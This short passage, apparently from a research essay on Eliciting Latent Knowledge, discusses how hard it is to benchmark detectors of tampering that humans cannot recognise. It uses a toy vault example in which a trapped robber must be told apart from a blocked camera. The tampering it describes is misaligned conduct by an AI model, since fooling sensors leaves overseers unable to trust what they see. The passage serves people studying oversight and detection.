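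Better examples may solve some of these problems, but not the one that ELK started with, which is tampering that nobody can recognise. A case can't go into a benchmark unless somebody knows the right answer. Researchers can imitate such tampering by hiding facts they know themselves from the detector, as the toy vault does, but they would still have to assume that a method that works there also works where nobody knows the truth. Drawing a conclusion from a failure takes a weaker assumption. If a detector can't tell a trapped robber from a blocked camera on a small grid, there is little reason to trust it with a plan that no one understands.
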